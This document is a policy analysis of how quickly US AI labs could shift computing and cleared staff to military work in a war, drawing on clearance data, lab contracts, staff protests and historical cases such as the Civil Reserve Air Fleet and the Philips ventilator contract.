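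Monthly token counts for GenAI.mil and Maven would be more useful than the Pentagon's counts of users and prompts. If tokens grew tenfold while the number of users stayed the same, agents would be driving demand, and the 42-minute estimate would soon be out of date. The cloud companies could publish how many AI chips their classified regions hold and how busy they are. Regions running near full capacity in peacetime would have little room for a surge.

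The Pentagon could also test this by asking a lab or cloud company to provide 5,000 chips for unclassified cyber defense within 72 hours, then recording which jobs the company stopped to make room. If the chips came from idle capacity or from slowing commercial service, training would be fairly safe in a short war. If the company interrupted a training run, that would show that even a fairly small military request can disrupt training.

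## How quickly could lab staff move to military work?

The government has less power over a lab's staff than over its other resources, because the Defense Production Act excludes contracts of employment. A lab has to persuade its staff to move, and most of those who agree need a security clearance before they can do classified work. Engineers who already have clearance could start within days, but moving several hundred people would probably take most of a year.

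### The deployment clause

OpenAI made the clearest public commitment on staff in its February 2026 amendment for classified networks, which The Intercept reported on in September. It agreed to embed engineers with the military to help government employees install and use its system. These engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands and their service and theater components. A service component is a command's Army, Navy, Marine or Air Force part, and the theater components are presumably the headquarters and forces in one region.

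The list of places is open-ended, so the clause could cover almost any unit that supports a war. But the word "can" means the clause permits these placements without requiring them. The Intercept reported no number of engineers, no deadline and no right for the Pentagon to demand more engineers, though the government redacted much of the amendment. The clause is known only for OpenAI, the only lab whose classified contract was public in September.

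OpenAI promised cleared engineers and safety researchers as a safeguard against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It didn't say how many there would be or whether the researchers would see individual requests. If they do, a wartime surge in use would require OpenAI to find more cleared researchers to monitor the system as well as more people to run it.

The agreement limits where those engineers can be useful. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones and aircraft, so its staff wouldn't be fitting models into weapons under this contract. The company also said on March 2 that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use its services. Cyber Command is a combatant command, so OpenAI engineers could apparently work for it but not for the NSA. That split would be awkward to maintain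 in a cyber war because the two organizations share a commander and a base.

### What forward-deployed engineers do

Suppose supply officers at a combatant command want a model to predict which ships will run short of spare parts. A forward-deployed engineer would first watch how the officers do the job now. She would connect the model to the maintenance records, write instructions for it, and test it on last year's records, where the shortages are already known. Then she would sit with the officers while they used the tool, fix what went wrong, and report any faults she couldn't fix to the lab.

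This work requires good software skills and some patience with military databases, but it doesn't require a research scientist. Palantir's engineers do much of the same work in Maven.

Tuning a model is a different job, in which a specialist shows a trained model thousands of examples of the behavior the customer wants and a training program adjusts the weights to match. The specialist needs access to the weights and to training chips, and has to notice when the model has improved at the new task but become worse at others. Only the lab can do this for a model whose weights it keeps private, and few people at the lab have done it at the largest scale.

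The Pentagon values the labs' staff as well as their models. In June 2025, its officials told DefenseScoop that access to "top tier talent" from companies like OpenAI was critical for building AI agents for the military.

### Detachment 201 and other personal ties

In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201, a Reserve unit in which technology executives serve part-time as advisers without leaving their companies. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), the first four members, all made lieutenant colonels, were:

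- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer and by then an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up

Three more technology executives joined the Army's Detachment 201 in June 2026, none of them from a frontier lab. They were the technology chiefs of the internet security company Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. By then the Army had cut about a year from its process for commissioning skilled civilians directly as officers, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026).

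The Army's technology chief, Alex Miller, said the first members had helped place software developers in operational units, find ways to speed up munitions production, and adapt self-driving car technology to drones and ships. None of this involved moving lab staff, and the members couldn't easily arrange that because Army rules bar them from choosing suppliers and from any matter that affects their financial interests. Lawyers review each task the members take on. Miller said that Sankar couldn't deal with any AI program in his Reserve role but had been helpful on managing talent.

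Those rules partly address the conflict-of-interest concerns that officials and analysts raised with Military.com when the unit began. They also prevent the executives who know a lab best from using their military role to bring it into the war effort. Members do learn how the Army works and who makes decisions there, which could save their companies some time.

The detachment is also an unusual exception to the limits on compelling labor. Miller called its members "deployable assets", and the government can order reservists to full-time duty in a national emergency, so it could call up an OpenAI or Meta executive without a new draft law. But this applies to only seven people, most of whom manage engineers rather than tune models themselves.

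Former officials also connect the labs to the military. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA and Cyber Command. OpenAI also hired a former Pentagon official to lead its national security policy team, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*. Anthropic chose Steve Sloss, who came from Palantir, to deal with US intelligence agencies, and Poulson reported that Anthropic had worked with the Central Intelligence Agency since at least late 2023. These people know whom to contact in an emergency and what commanders are likely to need.

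OpenAI combined its public-sector work into a division called OpenAI for Government in June 2025. Its customers then included the Air Force Research Laboratory, Los Alamos and other national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Breaking Defense (2025). AI labs don't appear to publish the size of such divisions, and contract payments give only a rough idea. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, the $2 million first committed to OpenAI's prototype work and the $3.5 million that HigherGov lists for Cyber Command's training contract would together pay for about 11 people for a year. OpenAI may well employ several times that number at its own expense, but the total is probably small compared with its technical staff.

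### Security clearances

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles clearances for most contractors. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers, a contractor's employee currently waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. That includes 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation, and 126 for adjudication, in which officials decide on the evidence. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days.

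AI may shorten some of the clearance process. In June 2026, DCSA claimed that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An agency official said the aim was for AI to make many tiny decisions and pass the results to a person. But even if the investigation took no time, the average Top Secret case would still take 146 days unless adjudication also became faster.

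The official numbers aren't very precise. The 243-day figure covers all cases, whereas older reports counted only the fastest 90%, so comparing them would exaggerate any slowdown. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* found that the government's vetting council first put the average Secret clearance at 104 days for one quarter, then three months later put it at 92 days for the same quarter, without mentioning the change.

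Many people can start before the clearance process ends. DCSA decides on interim eligibility as it opens the investigation, according to its *Interim Clearances*. ClearanceJobs' *What is an interim security clearance?* puts the wait at 5 to 10 days after the applicant submits a properly completed form, while iQuasar's *Interim Clearances Serve as a 2026 Game-Changer in GovCon* (2026) estimates 30 to 90 days. iQuasar also says that about 70% of eligible cases with a clean first screening receive an interim Secret clearance. The company sells services to contractors, so its figures are weak evidence, but there seems to be no better public estimate of the success rate.

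DCSA can grant an interim clearance only if it has found nothing adverse about the applicant. An interim clearance also permits less than a final one. At the Secret level, it doesn't cover nuclear weapons data, NATO information or the material that protects military communications, according to *Time-to-Billing on a Cleared Hire*. An engineer with an interim Secret clearance could help with supply planning in a war in Europe but might be excluded from discussions of allied plans.

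The fastest route is to use people the government has already cleared. Within the Pentagon, transferring a vetted worker to a new organization takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. Lab employees who recently left the military or an intelligence agency may qualify.

A president can also let staff skip most of the wait. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* reports that in January 2025 Trump authorized interim access to top secret information for up to six months so his new staff could start work. The author, a former intelligence official, accepted the need for interim access but warned against letting it replace the background investigation. One White House aide worked for more than a year without completing the normal process.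 The danger would be greater at a lab than at most employers, because a spy could steal both military secrets and model weights.

A war would lengthen the queue for background investigations, because arms makers would be hiring at the same time as the labs. DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the fiscal third quarter, which ended in June. Five labs that each submitted 300 people would add only about 1% to that.

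### Citizenship and scarce skills

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance, apart from rare cases of limited access for foreigners. No lab seems to publish the share of its researchers who are not citizens, so the available figures are proxies:

- About 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at US universities come from abroad, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*.
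- Non-citizens earn most US doctorates in those fields, and roughly 70% of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, according to Lawfare.
- Meta's Superintelligence Lab started with 11 named researchers, all of them immigrants and seven of them born in China, according to Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.

These figures overstate the obstacle somewhat, because many immigrants become citizens. A Chinese-born researcher with a US passport can apply for a clearance, but the case may take longer because investigators examine foreign contacts and travel. The students are also younger than most lab staff, and some will go home or work elsewhere.

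Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to hire more foreign workers, though. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, government-certified applications for H-1B visas, which let companies employ skilled foreigners, rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI, according to Business Today (2026). Google's fell by 64%. An application doesn't always lead to a hire, and the numbers are small next to the labs' total staff.

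Citizenship is less of an obstacle to unclassified work. A French researcher could help an American lab build an agent that repairs software in power stations. Export rules restrict technical data about weapons, but they generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a green card holder could work on some military projects without a clearance.

The number of people who can tune a frontier model is harder to estimate. The Economic Innovation Group lists counts of U.S. AI workers ranging from about 40,000 to 285,000, depending on the definition, and most of these people have never worked on a model that needs tens of thousands of chips. Meta's decision to build its new lab around 11 people suggests how much companies value a few specialists. Losing a dozen of them to a military project might hurt a lab's next model more than losing 100 ordinary engineers.

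### An example with 1,000 staff

Suppose a lab with 1,000 technical staff wants as many of them as possible to do classified work when a war begins. It already has a facility clearance and enough secure rooms, everyone who is willing applies in the first week, and nobody resigns. The table shows three cases. All the percentages are assumptions informed by the figures above.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
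|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 350 (35%) | 500 (50%) | 650 (65%) |
| Citizens willing to do the work | 140 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 585 (90%) |
| Willing citizens already cleared | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| New applicants | 130 | 280 | 555 |
| Interim clearance within a month | 26 (20%) | 98 (35%) | 333 (60%) |
| **Able to do classified work after one month** | **36** | **118** | **363** |
| Final clearance within a year | 65 (50%) | 196 (70%) | 472 (85%) |
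| **Able to do classified work after one year** | **75** | **216** | **502** |

The middle case assumes that 70% of applicants get an interim clearance, half of them in the first month. It also assumes that only 70% get a final clearance within a year, because some cases take much longer than the 243-day average and some applicants fail. The one-year totals are a little low because they leave out people who still have only an interim clearance.

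In the middle case, about one in eight of the staff could do classified work after a month and about one in five after a year. Very few would be model specialists. If 50 of the 1,000 staff could tune a frontier model, and they were as likely as their colleagues to pass each step, the lab would have about six cleared specialists after a month and 11 after a year. It would have fewer if specialists are more often foreign citizens, as the proxies suggest.

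How quickly staff could move depends heavily on whether their lab has a facility clearance. A lab without one would normally have to get it before its staff could do classified work for the company, and Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. In the first month, almost none of an uncleared lab's staff could move to classified work unless a cleared company or a government agency borrowed them. A lab with existing defense ties already has its clearance.

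Peacetime ties could also increase the number of cleared staff. If the lab in the middle case had cleared 100 people before the war instead of 20, about 170 could do military work after a month instead of 118. More importantly, 100 of them could start in the first week.

### Protest and support

The percentage of staff willing to do military work is the weakest assumption in the table. The best-known case of refusal is the 2018 protest after which Google gave up Project Maven. According to Fortune (2024), thousands of employees feared that their work would help kill people and argued that they hadn't signed up to work with the military.

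The 2026 protest was smaller and failed. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. They warned that the military could use the technology "in inhumane or extremely harmful ways". A Google spokesperson replied that the company opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. DW reported that Google signed the deal anyway.

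Google's parent company employs well over 150,000 people, so the letter's signers were less than half a percent of its staff. They would matter much more if most of them were among the few thousand people who build Gemini. A letter is also a poor measure of how many people would refuse an assignment, since some signers would do the work if asked and some who dislike it never sign.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, but one resignation is weak evidence of how many others would leave. Altman tried to reassure staff. According to Fortune (2026), he told employees at a company meeting around the time of the February agreement that the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract and would not force the company to make a model comply if it refused a task. A lab that dropped such terms during a war might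 lose people who had accepted the work because of them.

Support is harder to count because people who favor defense work rarely write open letters about it. Weil and Bosworth volunteered for the Army Reserve, but they are executives and don't represent their engineers. There is reason to expect less resistance than in 2018, because anyone who joined OpenAI or Google since early 2025 knew, or could easily have known, that the company sold to the military. These employees can less easily argue that they didn't sign up for military work, and people who strongly objected have had nearly two years to leave.

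### Would an attack on the United States change this?

No public survey seems to have asked lab employees what they would do after an attack on the United States. The Google letter appeared in the run-up to the May agreements, when the United States was probably already at war with Iran, so war by itself doesn't end employees' objections. But the 2026 protests are an imperfect guide, because the United States had started that war and few Americans at home were in danger.

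An attack that killed Americans would surely persuade more people. After September 11, 2001, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported military action in Afghanistan. But enlistment in the armed forces rose only modestly, so public support for a war is a poor guide to how many people will change jobs for it. Lab staff would have an easier choice than recruits, because they could keep their pay and colleagues and work mostly from an office.

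If an attack raised the share of willing citizens in the middle case from 60% to 90%, about 170 people could do classified work after a month, the same number as if the lab had cleared 100 people in advance. After a year, about 320 could. Greater willingness would help, but citizenship and the clearance process would still limit the number of people available.

A war with China might also reduce the number of staff available for military work. The Chinese government could put pressure on Chinese-born researchers who have family in China. US officials might distrust these researchers and deny them access even to unclassified military projects. A lab would probably keep them on commercial research, but it could lose some of its best specialists for military work when it wanted them most.

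### A small group or a general diversion

A lab could realistically move a small group early. Thirty engineers and five model specialists who already had clearances could help several commands install new models in the first week. Their absence would hardly slow a lab with 1,000 technical staff, unless all five specialists came from the team training the next model. OpenAI's deployment clause, cleared researchers and government division help prepare it for such a move.

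A general diversion would mean taking several hundred researchers off commercial work for months to build military systems. None of the published contract language requires this. Clearances wouldn't prevent it entirely, because uncleared staff could harden civilian networks or tune a model on unclassified examples that cleared colleagues then test on secret data. But the Pentagon would struggle to use so many people at once. Each new team would need data and military users who can explain the problem, and those users would be busy fighting.

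The Pentagon would also have a good reason to leave most researchers in their current jobs. If a lab's next model is much better at finding software flaws, finishing it three months sooner could help the military more than a few hundred extra engineers writing prompts. That argument is strongest in a long war, when the next model would arrive in time to be useful. If officials expected a war to last six weeks, they might want the researchers immediately, but few of them would have clearances before it ended.

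## Have peacetime defense ties sped up conversion before?

No frontier lab has been through a large war, so any estimate of the time its defense ties would save rests on assumptions. Other industries have made similar peacetime arrangements, with mixed results. The Army paid civilian factories to learn munitions work before the Second World War, and airlines have pledged aircraft to the military since the early 1950s. Both arrangements seem to have helped. A medical company also held a contract for emergency ventilators, but it had delivered none when Covid-19 arrived.

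### Educational orders

American factories were slow to arm the country's troops in the First World War. General John Pershing found it "odd" that a nation so good at manufacturing was still short of war machines after a year and a half (quoted in Gropman, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). Congress responded with the National Defense Act of 1920, which let the Army and Navy place "educational orders" to prepare commercial producers for war work, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. But Congress didn't fund the orders until June 1938. Their purpose, according to the title of a 1938 Senate Committee on Military Affairs document, was to "familiarize private manufacturing establishments" with making munitions.

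*War "Education" for Industry Near* (2009), a blog's reprint of a press report from the time, says the Army planned to give small contracts, without competition, to firms that didn't make war supplies but could after slight changes to their plants. A clock maker, for instance, might make metal parts for artillery range finders. The first $2 million, roughly $45 million in today's money, was to last a year. Before choosing firms, the Army asked its branches which vital munitions would be hardest to buy in a war.

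That money couldn't reach many companies. If the average order was $100,000, the first year's funding covered 20 orders. By 1940 Army planners had surveyed 30,000 firms, so fewer than one in a thousand would have had any practice.

Early in the war in Europe, Time reported that Pressed Steel Car, a Pittsburgh maker of railroad cars, had an educational order for 15,000 shell forgings of 75 millimeters. Its competitor Pullman-Standard was tooling up part of a Pennsylvania plant to fill a $3 million Allied order for 200,000 larger forgings. The magazine didn't mention any educational order for Pullman-Standard, so a firm could apparently win a much bigger job without one.

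Army historians have mostly treated the program as useful but too small and too late to change the pace of rearmament. The evidence doesn't support a firm estimate of how many months it saved, because the Army picked firms that needed only slight changes and would have converted faster than average anyway. American manufacturers were also gaining experience making munitions from British and French orders between 1939 and 1941.

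Army officers wrote four industrial mobilization plans between the wars. Gropman reports that the last, in 1939, ran to 18 pages plus annexes, and that the government never used it. All four assumed that mobilization would start on the day war was declared, but President Roosevelt began it gradually, well before Pearl Harbor. The plans also left the hardest supply problems unsolved. In 1936 the Army's supply staff judged that it could equip the first troops of a mobilization with nearly everything except such items as airplanes, tanks and antiaircraft guns. The educational orders, by contrast, at least put some firms to work on items the Army expected to be short of.

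### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The military doesn't own enough transport aircraft for a large war. After the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49, it set up the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF), in which airlines promise aircraft and crews for an emergency. Participating airlines sign a contract with the military's US Transportation Command and get preference when the Pentagon buys peacetime flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation*. This business was worth about $700 million a year to 32 airlines in 1990, according to StrategyPage's *Air Transportation* (2003).

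The fleet has three stages, each larger than the last. The head of Transportation Command can activate a stage with the defense secretary's approval. Air Mobility Command, the Air Force's transport arm, requires an airline to have aircraft and qualified crews ready within 24 to 72 hours of an assignment, depending on the stage. The airline still flies and maintains its own planes under civilian safety rules, while the military chooses the missions.

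| Activation | Aircraft called up | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | 38 (17 passenger, 21 cargo) | About two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait |
| January 1991 | Up to 116, including the first 38 | As the bombing of Iraq began |
| February 2003 | 78 (47 passenger, 31 cargo) | About five weeks before the invasion of Iraq |
| August 2021 | 18, from six airlines | Eight days after the evacuation of Kabul began |

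A Pentagon statement quoted by TheBlaze dates the second call-up to February 2002, but StrategyPage reported it as news in February 2003, so the earlier date is probably an error.

The Gulf War was the biggest test of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF). By May 1991, CRAF airlines had flown 5,460 missions, carrying 726,000 passengers and 230,000 tons of cargo for $1.4 billion, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation. That is about $256,000 a mission. LMI's *Review of Strategic Mobility Programs* noted that the program was 38 years old when the military first used it, so airlines had received the peacetime benefits for decades before they had to honor their pledge.

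In 2021 the six airlines flew from staging bases in the region, not from Kabul, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. TheBlaze quoted a military spokesman who said that talks with the airlines had begun the week before and that some had volunteered planes. The defense secretary then ordered more airlines to honor their obligations because demand was so great, so the pledge served as a backstop to voluntary help.

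Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that a peacetime tie speeds conversion, because the obligation was specific and the military called on it repeatedly. But the 24 to 72 hours is a deadline, not a measured result, and nobody can observe how many planes the airlines would have volunteered without CRAF. Idle planes cost an airline little to lend, and according to StrategyPage, volunteering was easier in 2003 because the airline business was depressed.

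### Ventilators

In 2014, after an earlier deal with another company failed, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed to pay Philips, a Dutch electronics company, $13.8 million to design a simple ventilator for the national emergency stockpile. The government could then buy 10,000 of them at $3,280 each, according to ProPublica. According to TribLive's summary of a report by congressional investigators, Philips was originally due to deliver by June 2019, but the government kept extending the deadline. Regulators cleared the design in July 2019, and HHS placed its order that September.

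Philips had almost a year to make a single ventilator and another two years to finish the order of 10,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US company selling ventilators developed with tax dollars overseas, ProPublica finds*. Meanwhile, its Pennsylvania plant made more expensive commercial versions, which Philips sold in the United States and overseas. The company told ProPublica that its contract allowed it to sell the commercial versions first.

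Philips offered to speed up delivery of the ventilators when the United States confirmed its first coronavirus case in January 2020. The administration didn't respond until March, DOTmed reported, and then agreed to a further extension. The stockpile had received none of the ventilators when a March 10 contract change called for delivery "as soon as possible", a phrase that the Defense Production Act rules don't accept as a date.

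On April 7 the government ordered 43,000 of Philips's commercial model, the Trilogy EV300, for about $15,000 each, more than four times the price it had negotiated for the stockpile version. Staff of the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy concluded that the government would have overpaid by as much as $500 million, based on thousands of pages of documents, including both contracts and ten modifications to the first. That figure is roughly the price difference multiplied by 43,000, so it depends on the two models being interchangeable, which Philips could dispute.

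General Motors had no stockpile contract and had never made a ventilator. Ventec, a small company near Seattle, already sold a ventilator but made it only in small numbers. The two began working together in March 2020. On April 8 HHS gave GM a $489 million contract for 30,000 of Ventec's machines by the end of August. GM converted part of an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, delivered the first machines within weeks and finished the order on time.

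Philips also expanded quickly once it had the emergency contract. Philips (2020) reported that it had quadrupled production and delivered 12,300 ventilators by the end of August, when HHS ended the order early. GM and Ventec made more than twice as many over the same months. This comparison can't isolate the effect of earlier government ties, because Ventec also had a design ready and GM had spare factory space and parts suppliers. Both contracts carried priority ratings under the Defense Production Act.

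Still, the facts about the stockpile contract are well documented, and they count against the idea that any tie helps. Full delivery would have provided 10,000 ventilators, a small part of what the country thought it needed, since HHS had contracted for more than 156,000 by the end of August. But those 10,000 would have been in storage in March, when hospitals were searching for ventilators and GM hadn't built any.

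### Where the labs stand

The educational orders were meant to give manufacturers practice on the actual task. Philips had practiced designing a stockpile ventilator and building a different one for sale. The labs have had real practice in one area, running their models on military networks for daily users. Replacing Claude in 2026 gave OpenAI and xAI months of that work during a war. The labs' tabletop exercises with the Pentagon are closer to the Army's paper plans, as are the agreements with companies that had no model to install when they signed.

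Nobody appears to have practiced a surge. Firms learned from the educational orders how to make a part before they had to make hundreds of thousands, but moving from the sample to the large run was often the difficult step. A lab's equivalent of the large run would be increasing the military's share of its computing a hundredfold over a few days. GenAI.mil is lightly used, so it gives labs little practice at that.

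The labs are well behind the airlines on standing pledges, because no known lab contract promises extra capacity in an emergency. Under the Defense Production Act, a lab can take up to 15 working days just to answer an ordinary rated order. An airline in CRAF must have a plane and crew ready within three days, because it agreed to this in advance.

The Pentagon could copy the design of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. A first stage might require a lab to provide 1% of its inference capacity within 24 hours, and a second stage 5% within 72 hours. The lab would run the chips itself, as airlines fly their own planes. This would suit unclassified work such as network defense, but not secret work, because the separation rule excludes commercial chips. The fleet had a similar limit in 2021, when its airliners did not fly into Kabul.

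Peacetime business would be a weaker incentive for a lab than for an airline. The $700 million that airlines shared in 1990 is about $1.7 billion in today's money. Even if Anthropic got all of it, that would be 2% or 3% of its reported annual revenue rate in July 2026. Airlines also tend to have spare planes in a crisis, because fewer people travel. Commercial demand for AI might not fall in a war, and a lab that gave up 5% of its chips might have to turn away paying customers.

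Agreeing on prices in advance would help the labs least. Philips had agreed to a price years ahead, but that didn't help because its contract set no firm delivery date and gave the order no priority over commercial sales. The low price may even have made things worse, since Philips could sell each machine to another buyer for several times as much. The labs already publish what they charge per token, so an agreed price would save only a few days of negotiation. A promised quantity and a deadline would help much more.

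Philips's failure is also less relevant to models than to chips, because a lab can copy a finished model in days, while chips, like ventilators, have to be manufactured. If the Pentagon assumed that its prototype contract would let it buy computing power later, it would be making the mistake HHS made with its option to buy 10,000 ventilators.

### Does punishing a partner deter others?

These cases are a useful guide only if companies want peacetime ties, and the government's treatment of Anthropic may have changed that. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at CSIS, told Wired in 2026 that companies that try a little defense contracting had learned that the department will pull them all the way in. Anthropic similarly said the designation would set "a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government", as The Decoder reported. Anthropic was defending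 itself, but a group of former military and intelligence officials also called the move a dangerous precedent in an open letter, according to Semafor.

Companies have good reason to worry about close defense ties. A lab that adapts a model for the military gives up part of its protection under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic also went further than its rivals in sending engineers and installing its model, which made it the target when the two sides disagreed. A cautious executive might conclude that it is safer to serve customers who can easily leave.

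The Pentagon says the opposite happened. Nine weeks after the break with Anthropic, eight companies had signed agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports that Michael, at a conference in May, called these agreements a "counterstatement" and a declaration by the biggest technology companies that they support the armed forces "for all lawful use cases". Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president, told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that the department wanted to replace Anthropic with four suppliers rather than one.

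Eight signatures in nine weeks are fairly strong evidence against a general boycott. They are weaker evidence that nobody was deterred, because companies that decided to stay away didn't announce it. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's xAI already had contracts with the Pentagon, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sold it cloud services, so six of the eight were existing suppliers with business to protect. Some may have signed partly because they had seen what happened to Anthropic.

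The Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) suggests that a wartime obligation need not deter companies from joining a defense program. The government has compelled airlines to fly for it in three emergencies, and airlines have kept joining. David Atkinson, who manages the program, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he didn't expect to lose any carriers at that point, although some were struggling to pay for new planes. Aviation Today (2021) reported that all the participating airlines publicly supported that year's call-up, though they were unlikely to complain in public about evacuating refugees. Airlines know beforehand how many planes they may have to provide and how soon, but they have no veto over which war the planes serve. The Pentagon could therefore fairly argue that Anthropic asked for something the airlines never had.

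The airlines face a limit on quantity, while the labs' published terms contain none and leave the purpose to the government's lawyers, so a lab is much less able to estimate the burden a tie could impose. Any deterrent effect would probably not show up in a count of suppliers. A lab could sign an agreement and sell its model through a cloud company's service, but decline to build a special military version or send engineers. The Pentagon would still have its eight suppliers, but fewer would have the experience on military systems that made Claude so useful and so hard to remove.
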